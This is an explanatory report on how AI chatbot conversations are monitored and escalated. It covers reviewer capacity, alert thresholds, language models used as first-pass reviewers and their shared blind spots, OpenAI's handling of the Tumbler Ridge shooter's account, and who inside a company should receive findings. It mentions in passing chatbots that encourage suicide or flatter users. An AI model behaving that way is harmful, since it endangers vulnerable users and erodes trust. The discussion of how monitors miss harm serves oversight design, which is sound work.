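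These results suggest that reviewers should take regular breaks and change tasks, though neither study tested a rotation schedule. They also suggest that spreading planted cases through the day would work better than holding a single training session each morning. A company can find a suitable shift length by comparing how many planted cases its reviewers miss in the first and last hours of a shift.

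Grouping similar flags lets a reviewer keep one set of warning signs in mind. Suppose 200 of the 1,095 flags concern self-harm and 60 of those 200 are real. Then 30 percent of the self-harm flags are real, compared with 4 percent of the other 895, so reviewers who read the other flags need planted cases more. Long runs of nearly identical conversations may also cause the errors that Pesenti and colleagues found. One compromise is to group flags by type of harm but mix clear and borderline cases within each group.

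Grouping cases can also reveal a shared cause. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues found that some faults in AI-written recommendations were concentrated in particular genres. For instance, comparisons between stand-up specials could match them by surface labels and ignore their very different cultural contexts. Someone who reads one such case among hundreds of unrelated ones may miss the pattern.

### Setting the threshold by capacity

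A more sensitive check doesn't always help reviewers find more harm. The table below compares three invented settings for the same check. The last column assumes that reviewers miss real cases at rates interpolated from the 2005 experiment, so it is only an illustration.

| Setting | Recall | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags a day | Precision | Reading time | Harmful cases reviewers recognize |
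|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.03% | 380 | 21% | 32 hours | 71 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 9% | 91 hours | 79 |
| Loose | 99% | 0.5% | 5,099 | 2% | 425 hours | 73 |

The loose setting takes more than four times as much reading as the middle one, yet reviewers recognize fewer harmful cases because they miss more of them among so many false alarms. The result is far worse if the company can't hire enough reviewers. Five reviewers on duty around the clock have 120 hours a day, enough to read 28 percent of the flags. If they read in order of arrival, they would see only about 28 harmful conversations. If they read the highest scores first, they would start with the same flags as under the middle setting.

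The company can also use the table to decide what to do with extra reviewers. At the middle setting, the check misses five harmful conversations a day, and reviewers fail to recognize another 16 that they read. A second reading of every flag would take another 91 hours and could catch some of the 16, while a more sensitive check could catch at most the other five. In this example, a second reading is the better use of the time, unless reviewers tend to miss the same cases.

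The company can set the threshold based on the reviewing hours available. If it wants its five reviewers to be busy no more than 80 percent of the time, they have 96 hours for reading, enough for about 1,150 flags. It can choose the score that produces about that many flags on a normal day. It should then keep that score fixed for a while, because a strict daily quota would hide a surge in harm by cutting off the extra cases. It needs reserve reviewers to read those cases on days when flags surge.

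Cutting the reading time per flag from five minutes to three would fit the 1,095 flags into 55 hours, but it would risk hasty judgments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists available time as one of the factors that make oversight effective. It also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent.

### Language models as first-pass reviewers

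*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) suggests using a language model to filter flagged content before people review it, when most of the queue is harmless. Alternatively, the model and a person can both label the same content, and more people can review it if the model gives a different label with high confidence.

Suppose the model passes on 95 percent of the real cases in the example queue and only 10 percent of the false alarms. Reviewers then receive about 190 flags, of which 90 are real. Their reading time falls from 91 hours to 16, and precision rises to 47 percent, which should also help them recognize the real cases. But the model wrongly dismisses about five harmful conversations a day.

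The saving is smaller if the model makes the same mistakes as the automated check. Both may wrongly flag a violent scene from a user's novel, for example. If the model passes half of the false alarms on to human reviewers, they need 49 hours to read 590 flags. Shared mistakes are more dangerous when the company uses the model to look for what the check missed. An independent model might recognize nearly all of the five harmful conversations that go unflagged each day, but one that misreads the same slang as the check might recognize none, and the company would wrongly conclude that its check misses nothing.

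Kong and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk in their work at Netflix. They used a second model to judge whether their AI grader had rejected a text for the same reason as a person, and both models came from the same family. People therefore checked 300 of the second model's verdicts and agreed with 98.6 percent of them. This limits the concern, but comparing reasons is easier than spotting faults. Shared blind spots are another reason for people to read some unflagged conversations.

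The share of a model's decisions that people should recheck depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work but 29.6 percent of the second's, probably because the second was better at identifying its own doubtful cases. In a queue of 1,095 flags, the same difference would add about 105 readings a day, or nearly nine hours of work.

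For measuring errors, the number of dismissals rechecked matters more than the percentage. In the example, the model dismisses about 6,300 flags a week, including 33 real cases. If people recheck 300 at random and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 percent for the share of dismissals that were wrong. Those rechecks take 25 hours a week, while using the model saves 75 hours of reading a day. But a random 5 percent would include only one or two of the 33 wrongly dismissed cases, so it would measure the model's performance without protecting most of the people affected by its errors. If a flag suggests immediate danger, a person should read it whatever the model decides. For other flags, people can recheck the lowest-confidence dismissals as well as the random sample.

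Reviewers should do these rechecks without seeing the model's verdict. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which people shifted their judgments toward a model's prediction when they were shown it.

Each week, Netflix compared its grader with human raters on a mix of texts that the grader had passed at once, texts it had passed after revision and texts it had rejected. At least three people rated each text, and their majority verdict was treated as correct. A grader score more than two standard deviations below the average rater's would have triggered an alert. This never happened in a five-week live test, but the weekly reading revealed problems that the scores didn't show, such as texts that met every criterion and still read oddly.

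This rule adjusts for difficult samples, since people also disagree more about those, but it can be too lenient. If three raters score 90, 80 and 70 percent, the standard deviation is 10 points and the grader passes with 60 percent, which is lower than any rater's score. For serious harms, a company should also set a minimum recall that doesn't depend on how much its reviewers disagree.

### The cost to reviewers

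Reading violent or abusive material can harm reviewers. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* notes that moderation, which volunteers do on Reddit, takes a psychological toll. Ndichu and colleagues link heavy alert loads to burnout among security analysts, whose material is usually far less disturbing.

Several of the measures above increase this exposure. With twelve reviewers and no first-pass model, each reviewer reads about eight harmful conversations a day. If a model filters the queue and the company cuts the team to two, each reads 45. Adding 155 planted cases raises the whole team's total from 95 to 250. Double review doubles the exposure, and grouping cases by type of harm can leave one person reading about child abuse all day.

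A company should therefore limit how much disturbing material each person reads, as well as how many hours they work. If the limit is ten harmful conversations a day (an invented figure), the 90 that the model sends for review need nine reviewers, although reading the whole queue takes only 16 hours of work. The reviewers can spend the rest of their time checking random samples of ordinary conversations and rechecking conversations the model dismissed, most of which are harmless.

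## What do AI companies do with conversations flagged as dangerous?

When a reviewer confirms that a flagged conversation is dangerous, the company has to decide whether to warn the user, close the account, tell a parent or call the police. It often has to decide based on a few messages, without being sure who wrote them or whether the writer meant them.

### OpenAI's steps from flag to police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Software first screens activity using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When the software flags a conversation or an account, trained staff read it in context and look for patterns in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, decide that the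 user has broken the company's rules, or pass the case on for closer examination.

If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. Banned users can appeal.

OpenAI staff investigate further only when a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, and they use structured criteria to assess the risk. Under these criteria, a user can be judged a risk without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If staff find an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

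A ban depends on what the user has already written, whereas a referral requires a prediction of what the user will do next. Many users may meet the threshold for a ban but not for a referral, and for them the process can end with a closed account. The company can then no longer monitor them, so it won't know if a banned user keeps planning an attack somewhere else.

The referral criterion covers only harm to others. When users may harm themselves, ChatGPT shows them local crisis services and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases it directs them to emergency help.

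OpenAI doesn't say how long any of these steps takes. If a flag waited two days for a reviewer and the deeper investigation took another three, a threat to attack someone the next day would reach the police four days after the planned attack, however good the criteria were. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's actual delays are shorter or longer than this.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic likewise combines software with human reviewers, as the first section described. The company can warn users or, in severe cases, close their accounts.

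Anthropic also studies Claude's use without having staff read individual conversations. In December 2024 it described a system called Clio, in which a model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups with too few users, so staff see only broad patterns and how common they are.

Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers asking about their own résumés and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. This kind of analysis is useful for detecting drift, coordinated misuse and false alarms, but it would probably miss one person planning an attack, because it does not show groups that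 small.

According to its developer documentation in 2025, Google kept prompts and replies sent through its Gemini API for 55 days to look for abuse, and authorized employees could read flagged ones. Microsoft kept prompts and replies on its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days for the same purpose, according to its own documentation that year. It let some approved customers opt out of this monitoring, which left them responsible for finding dangerous users themselves.

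In these descriptions, none of the four companies states how much time passes between a flag and a human judgment. Retention periods don't settle this, because a company that keeps data for 30 days could review a flagged conversation within the hour or on the 29th day.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all published threat reports, which describe groups of accounts that misused their products. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned romance scammers, users with ties to the Chinese police and people running influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One of the operations tried to discredit the first woman to serve as Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed research institute, with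 a website of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding assistant in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations. Google published an analysis of state-backed hackers' use of Gemini in January 2025, and Microsoft published a threat report with OpenAI in February 2024.

These reports help other companies look for the same people, who often use several services at once. But they cover only selected cases, so they can't show what share of such campaigns the companies find. They also take time to prepare, which makes them a poor way to warn anyone of an attack planned for next week.

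### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. The B.C. government (2026) reported 27 wounded.

OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. According to one of the later lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Staff considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time.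 After the shooter's name became public, the company found that she had used a second account and reported it to the police.

The attack came eight months after the ban, so in June 2025 it was hardly imminent in the ordinary sense. A rule that requires imminence can exclude such a case even if reviewers apply it correctly.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. The company still required an imminent and credible risk to refer an account, but the user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account banned in June 2025.

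OpenAI has not made clear when the criteria changed. Global News asked for the date and reported that the company had not answered similar questions the day before. The date matters because a company can apply relaxed criteria to old cases as well as new ones. If OpenAI made the change before the shooting, reviewing accounts it had already banned for violence could have led to a referral in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess, for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), every message it had flagged in the past year.

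O'Leary also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detect banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

#### The lawsuits

In March, the parents of a critically wounded girl filed a civil suit alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, according to The Associated Press (2026). Families of seven victims sued in a San Francisco federal court in April, and 30 people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed complaints there on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, accusing it of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

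The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this and told Bond that the head of global affairs had no part in the original decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, and that public relations played no role.

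British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province alleges company leaders rejected their reviewers' advice to contact the police, and claims that a single phone call could have prevented the attack. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to hand over the conversations. OpenAI replied that the attack was "an unspeakable tragedy" and that it remained committed to working with governments and the police. When Weichel wrote, no court had tested the allegations.

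OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits and let British Columbia's courts hear them, arguing that they involve the province's policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. It also argues that much of the evidence about causes is in the province, where a California court cannot subpoena it, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Sharma responds that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on December 5 that a California judge had ordered the conversations to be made public.

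The plaintiffs and OpenAI agree that the software flagged the account and that people read the case, then closed the account without telling the police. A faster or more sensitive check would therefore have made little difference in June 2025. They disagree about why the police weren't told. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators reached the right judgment but someone with more authority overruled it, which calls for a change in who decides. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a criterion that was too strict, and the criterion needs to change.

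The conversations may show how specific the threats were, but they can't show what a police visit would have achieved. Officers would have had to identify the user, take the threat seriously and have legal grounds to act, and any action they took would have had to stay effective for eight months.

### Reports to police and child-protection investigators

OpenAI may notify several people or organizations about a user, each for a different reason:

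| Recipient | Reason for the notice | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Over 200 in July–September 2026 |
| National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | Child sexual abuse material or danger to a child | 126,597 reports in January–June 2026 |
| Parent with a linked account | Possible acute distress, or a ban over violence | None |
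| Trusted contact chosen by an adult | The user may need support (announced as a plan in April 2026) | None |

The police referral figure comes from a post OpenAI published on October 30. It amounts to a little more than two referrals a day, or about one for every five million weekly ChatGPT users over the quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to an arrest.

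OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around June 20, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

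The man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see what he was responding to. A threatening sentence may mean something different if the chatbot was helping to write a story or had suggested the idea itself. Including both sides in a referral discloses more of a private conversation but gives police a better chance of recognizing a mistake.

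OpenAI reports child abuse to NCMEC, a US clearinghouse, about 300 times as often as it reports violent threats to the police. One likely reason is that a file can be illegal in itself, so reviewers don't have to predict what the user will do. Another is that NCMEC reviews each report and then passes it to law enforcement, according to OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025. With violent threats, OpenAI decides for itself which cases the police see.

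The total of 126,597 counts reports, not offenders or victims. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one file, and the total also includes supplements to earlier reports. The company's transparency page lists 126,226 pieces of content for the same six months. Better detection can also raise the count. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new tool for finding such material, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

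The police also request user data from OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, the company received 28 emergency requests, along with 146 requests for the content of conversations and 620 for other data, such as account details. For the previous six months, OpenAI reported receiving ten emergency requests and disclosing data in response to one. So OpenAI's own decisions now appear to start far more urgent cases than police requests do, since the police can generally ask only about users they already know of.

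### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, but they can't read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, with only the information they need to keep the child safe. Parents can do things that the police can't, such as staying with a child overnight or removing a weapon from the house.

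Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Under a milder measure announced in the October post, ChatGPT will be able to automatically end conversations with users of any age who seem fixated on violence. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company is working on notices to parents about these pauses.

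A pause gives the company an option between doing nothing and a permanent ban, and it can take effect before a person has read anything. It is also a good time for a triggered review. Several conversations about hurting someone are stronger evidence than one, and a reviewer who reads them during the pause can decide whether to restore access. OpenAI hasn't said whether every pause leads to a review.

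Parental notices reach only families that have linked their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the company automatically places users in the teen version if its software estimates that they are under 18. But the company can't identify a teenager's parents from an age estimate. Even for linked accounts, the alerts may fail. After its disputed test, the Youth AI Safety Institute warned that the teen version could give parents false confidence. A parent who expects an alert may take silence as a sign that all is well.

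OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a *trusted contact*, someone to notify if the user may need more support. The user chooses this person in advance, which removes much of the privacy objection. But people with nobody to name, who may be at high risk, get no protection from it. A user planning violence is also unlikely to name someone who would interfere.

Neither kind of notice was available when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. The reviewers had few options between closing the account and going to the police.

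Alerting a parent could also put a teenager in more danger if that parent's violence is causing the distress. Reviewers therefore need to read the surrounding conversation for signs of abuse at home before they send an alert, even though this takes time.

### Should companies refer more users to the police?

British Columbia's government wants the decision taken out of companies' hands. The B.C. government (2026) has called for Canada-wide standards that include clear reporting thresholds for serious safety concerns. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also told Bond that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, because the only people examining their safety systems are the ones who profit from them. (The next two sections discuss who inside a company should decide and what the law already requires.)

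Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, takes the opposite view in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), arguing that making companies liable for reporting what users write in private would undermine privacy and encourage more corporate surveillance. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares chatbots with email and says people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report their messages. Advocates quoted by The Logic (2026) likewise warn that efforts to prevent another attack could expose intimate conversations.

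The comparison with email has a weakness, since OpenAI's software already scans conversations for danger and its staff already read the flagged ones. A lower referral threshold would not by itself make staff read more conversations, but it would send more of the ones they read to the state. Geist's concern about surveillance applies more strongly to a legal duty, because a company that could be punished for missing a threat would have a reason to flag more conversations, keep them longer and refer doubtful cases to protect itself. The White Hatter, a Canadian website, similarly argues that without a nationally defined threshold, companies could report too much to reduce their liability or too little to protect privacy.

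The size of the trade-off depends on how many extra referrals it takes to find one more attacker. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users plan real attacks in a year. Under a strict threshold, the company makes 800 referrals, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, and 20 of them concern real attackers. Under a looser threshold, it makes 8,000 referrals and finds 30 real attackers. Apart from the 800, these figures are invented. The looser threshold finds ten more attackers but adds 7,190 mistaken referrals, about 720 for each additional attacker.

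Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on what the police do. If most mistaken referrals end with a short conversation at the door, many people would accept 720 of them to stop a school shooting. If one in a hundred leads to weeks in custody, the looser threshold would cause about 72 such detentions a year. Some police visits to people in a mental health crisis also cause serious harm. A company may not know who is using an account, so officers could visit the wrong person.

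It also depends on how often a referral prevents the attack. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, the ten extra referrals prevent five attacks, and the number of mistaken referrals per prevented attack doubles to about 1,440.

The effect on what users say is the hardest to measure. Someone who expects a visit from the police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. If more than a third of the real attackers went silent because of the looser threshold, it would find fewer than 20 of them, which is fewer than the strict threshold would find. People who would never hurt anyone might go silent too, and the chatbot would lose its chance to calm them or direct them to help. This could include people who are thinking about suicide, even if the company refers only threats against other people to the police, because users may not know that.

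Police capacity also limits how many cases companies can refer. The White Hatter asks whether the authorities could handle the volume, citing OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most people in distress threaten nobody, so that figure is a poor guide to how many are dangerous. But distress alone can't be the threshold, because referring even 1 percent of these users would mean 5,600 cases a week, compared with about 15 now, and real threats could get lost among them.

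Some supporters of regulation also doubt that it should start with police reporting. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* favors bringing chatbots under Canada's proposed online safety law, with mandatory risk assessments, published plans for reducing the risks and an independent enforcer. But it cautions against a "reporting-first approach", citing privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

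A company can lower its thresholds for less intrusive steps without changing the one for contacting police. A second review by a behavioral expert takes about an hour of staff time and doesn't disclose the user's conversations to anyone outside the company. If the expert is still worried, the company can pause the account or review it again after a week. A user banned for discussing gun violence would then get an expert's assessment even if the first reviewer saw no imminent plan. The police threshold would matter less because fewer cases would depend on one judgment made on one day. The company would still need a rule for referring users to police, since experts will sometimes conclude that a user is dangerous but not about to act. For those cases, the Tumbler Ridge attack is a strong argument for dropping the imminence requirement when the threat is credible and grave.

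OpenAI has promised data that could help settle where the police threshold should be. It plans to publish a *Community Safety Report* every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will describe how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and other dangers, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the October post didn't give the number of conversations ended, accounts paused or accounts banned. Rijo found no commitment to include bans or referrals by country in the new report.

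The most useful data would be the time from flag to human judgment, the time from judgment to referral, and what the police found in each case. If they found no danger in 190 of 200 cases, the threshold would already be producing many mistaken referrals, and lowering it would probably increase their share. If they found danger in 150, OpenAI would probably be leaving many dangerous users unreported. The company can learn these outcomes only if the police tell it, so each referral should include a request for a reply.

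## Who inside the company should receive which report?

The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge account is partly about who inside OpenAI had the final say. Any company that monitors an AI system has to settle that question before its monitoring turns up a finding. When choosing who should receive a report, it helps to ask whether the person can act on the finding, whether they understand what it means, and whether they would lose something by acting on it.

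US bank regulators use much the same tests for the people who check a bank's mathematical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge" by experts who know enough to criticize a model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get it changed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* makes the related point that people can intervene in an AI system only if they can tell when action is needed and control the means to take it.

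The table applies the tests to six possible recipients at a chatbot company. The on-call engineer is the person whose turn it is to answer alarms, day or night, and the product owner is the manager responsible for the chatbot.

| Recipient | Can they act? | Do they understand the finding? | What could they lose by acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Can reverse a release within minutes | Knows the software, but usually can't judge a suicidal user's conversation | Little, apart from blame for an unnecessary reversal |
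| Product owner | Can change the product and its priorities | Knows the users and the recent changes | Launch dates, growth targets, perhaps a bonus |
| Safety team | Often can only recommend | Best placed to judge the harm | Little, and it may gain by finding problems |
| Chief executive | Can order almost anything | Depends on summaries | Revenue and reputation |
| Board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Depends on summaries and meets rarely | Less, if its members don't work for the company |
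| Internal or outside auditor | Can't change the product | Knows whether staff followed the process | An outside auditor could lose the contract |

None of them passes all three tests, so each serious finding should go to at least two people with different weaknesses. If the chatbot is encouraging suicide, the safety team can judge the conversations and the engineer can reverse the release. The product owner needs every finding about the product, because the product team will probably have to fix the problem, but shouldn't be the only recipient or decide whether anyone else receives them. Even in good faith, someone with a launch date and happy test users will tend to discount a vague warning, as OpenAI did with its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues list organizational incentives and culture among the obstacles common to every kind of monitoring.

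A company can also change what a role is allowed to do. Suppose reversing a release unnecessarily costs $20,000, while a real fault does $200,000 of harm in the hours it takes to find an executive who can approve a reversal. Letting the safety team order reversals itself is then cheaper if more than one in eleven suspected faults is real. The safety team bears little of the cost, so it may order too many reversals, and the company should record how many proved justified. The company can wait to restore the release until the product owner and the safety team agree.

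### Severity levels and escalation timers

Companies that run online services usually give each incident a severity level, which determines who hears about it and how fast they must respond. For the chatbot, the levels might look like this (the times are invented):

| Level | Example | First recipients | Time to acknowledge | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release has made the chatbot encourage suicide | On-call engineer and safety lead on duty | 5 minutes | Each one's backup after 5 minutes, department head after 10, chief executive after 15 |
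| 2 | The automated check for self-harm has stopped running | On-call engineer | 30 minutes | Backup after 30 minutes, head of engineering after an hour |
| 3 | Flattery has risen from 5 to 10 percent of conversations | Product owner and safety team | One working day | Their managers on the next working day |
| 4 | The chatbot gives some wrong restaurant addresses | Product team's queue | One week | Listed as overdue in the monthly report |

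Acknowledging an alarm means accepting responsibility for it, usually by pressing a button on a phone. If the person called doesn't do this in time, software calls the next person. Suppose the engineer, the backup and the head of engineering each miss one call in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one alarm in 1,000, and the extra waiting averages about half a minute per alarm. Calling all three at once would save that half minute but disturb three people every time, and each might assume that another will answer. On a public holiday the misses won't be independent, so the company should test the chain with unannounced drills.

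Acknowledging a Level 1 incident doesn't stop the harm, so a second timer can escalate it to someone more senior if nobody has chosen an action within, say, 30 minutes.

The level should reflect the worst plausible harm given the evidence so far, because waiting for certainty adds to the detection delay. Any reviewer should be able to raise it alone, but lowering it should require the agreement of someone outside the product team, who has no stake in the launch. The drawback is that some Level 1 alarms will turn out to be minor. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google engineers recommend at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, since each takes about six hours to handle, including follow-up.

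### How banks handle faulty models

Banks use models to price loans and estimate losses, and their regulators have spent years working out who should be told when a model goes wrong. The most detailed current text is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to UK banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

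At a bank, each model has an owner who is accountable for monitoring its performance. The owner, users or developers may do the monitoring, but independent validators have to consider whether that monitoring is adequate. Validators take no part in building the model and have no stake in its approval. Banks can support this independence with separate reporting lines and incentives. Validators also need enough standing, and the right incentives, to escalate serious problems promptly. An AI company could similarly let a product team run its own daily checks, provided that someone with no stake in the release examines how the team runs them.

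One senior manager, above the validators, is accountable for the whole arrangement. Internal auditors periodically examine whether it works and report to the board. The board decides how much error it will tolerate, then receives regular reports comparing results with that limit and noting any significant change in a model's performance. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for managers to decide that a bad result is acceptable after they see it. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and share the findings with their boards.

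Every bank should keep an inventory of its models that records who is responsible for validating each one, when it was last validated, the schedule for future validations and any outstanding fixes. An AI company could use almost the same list for its deployed systems.

US regulators have moved toward fewer fixed requirements. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced 2011 guidance that called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under the new guidance, the timing of validation depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. The guidance doesn't mention reports to a board of directors, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, confirms that the guidance excludes generative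 AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) says that the UK principles apply regardless of technology and that the authority discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025.

The two countries also differ on how much the reviewers' place in the organization matters. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies hold that good validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on where the validators sit. Separate reviewers can fail. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit trades in 2012, after its reviewers had approved a new risk model that contained spreadsheet errors. The bank's investigation found that the trading unit had pressed for a quick approval, and that the reviewers may have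 been more willing to overlook flaws as a result. Formal independence is therefore less useful if the people waiting for approval can pressure the reviewers. One simple safeguard is to log every request to speed up or soften a review and let the auditor read the log.

A chatbot needs reviews far more often than once a year, but the division of roles doesn't depend on the interval.

### Who decides under the AI companies' own frameworks

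Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The companies revise these documents, so later versions may assign roles differently from the 2025 versions compared here:

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives test results | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
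| Who decides on deployment | The same two people | The company's leaders, whom the board can overrule | The councils approve a plan for responding to the risk |
| How staff can report around their managers | Anonymously to the officer, or to board members if the report concerns the officer | Through the company's general policy on raising concerns | No separate channel in the framework |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the most power to halt a deployment and a strong commercial reason to go ahead. Each company has a check on the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant deployments, but Jared Kaplan, appointed to the role in 2024, is also a cofounder, so his authority and understanding are easier to establish than his independence. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company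 had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's members are more independent, but they depend on the company's leaders for much of their information.

These frameworks mostly concern the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. They offer little guidance on whom to alert if a chatbot begins encouraging suicide after business hours. Anthropic's policy comes closest, since it commits the company to rehearse emergencies, including one in which users find a serious way around a deployed model's safeguards and the company restricts access in response.

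Staff also need another way to report a finding when a manager doesn't pass it on. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. However, the channel is only for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only for reports about catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. A contractor who reviews conversations about self-harm may have no right to use it. A company can open its channel to everyone who handles findings and set a deadline shorter than a month for reports about ongoing harm.

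### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them. The fourth layer is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure problems are fixed.

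This is close to the UK arrangement for banks. It gives the people who run the controls, the people who check them and the auditor a route to the board, so a chief executive would have more difficulty blocking an unwelcome finding.

The September text had no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

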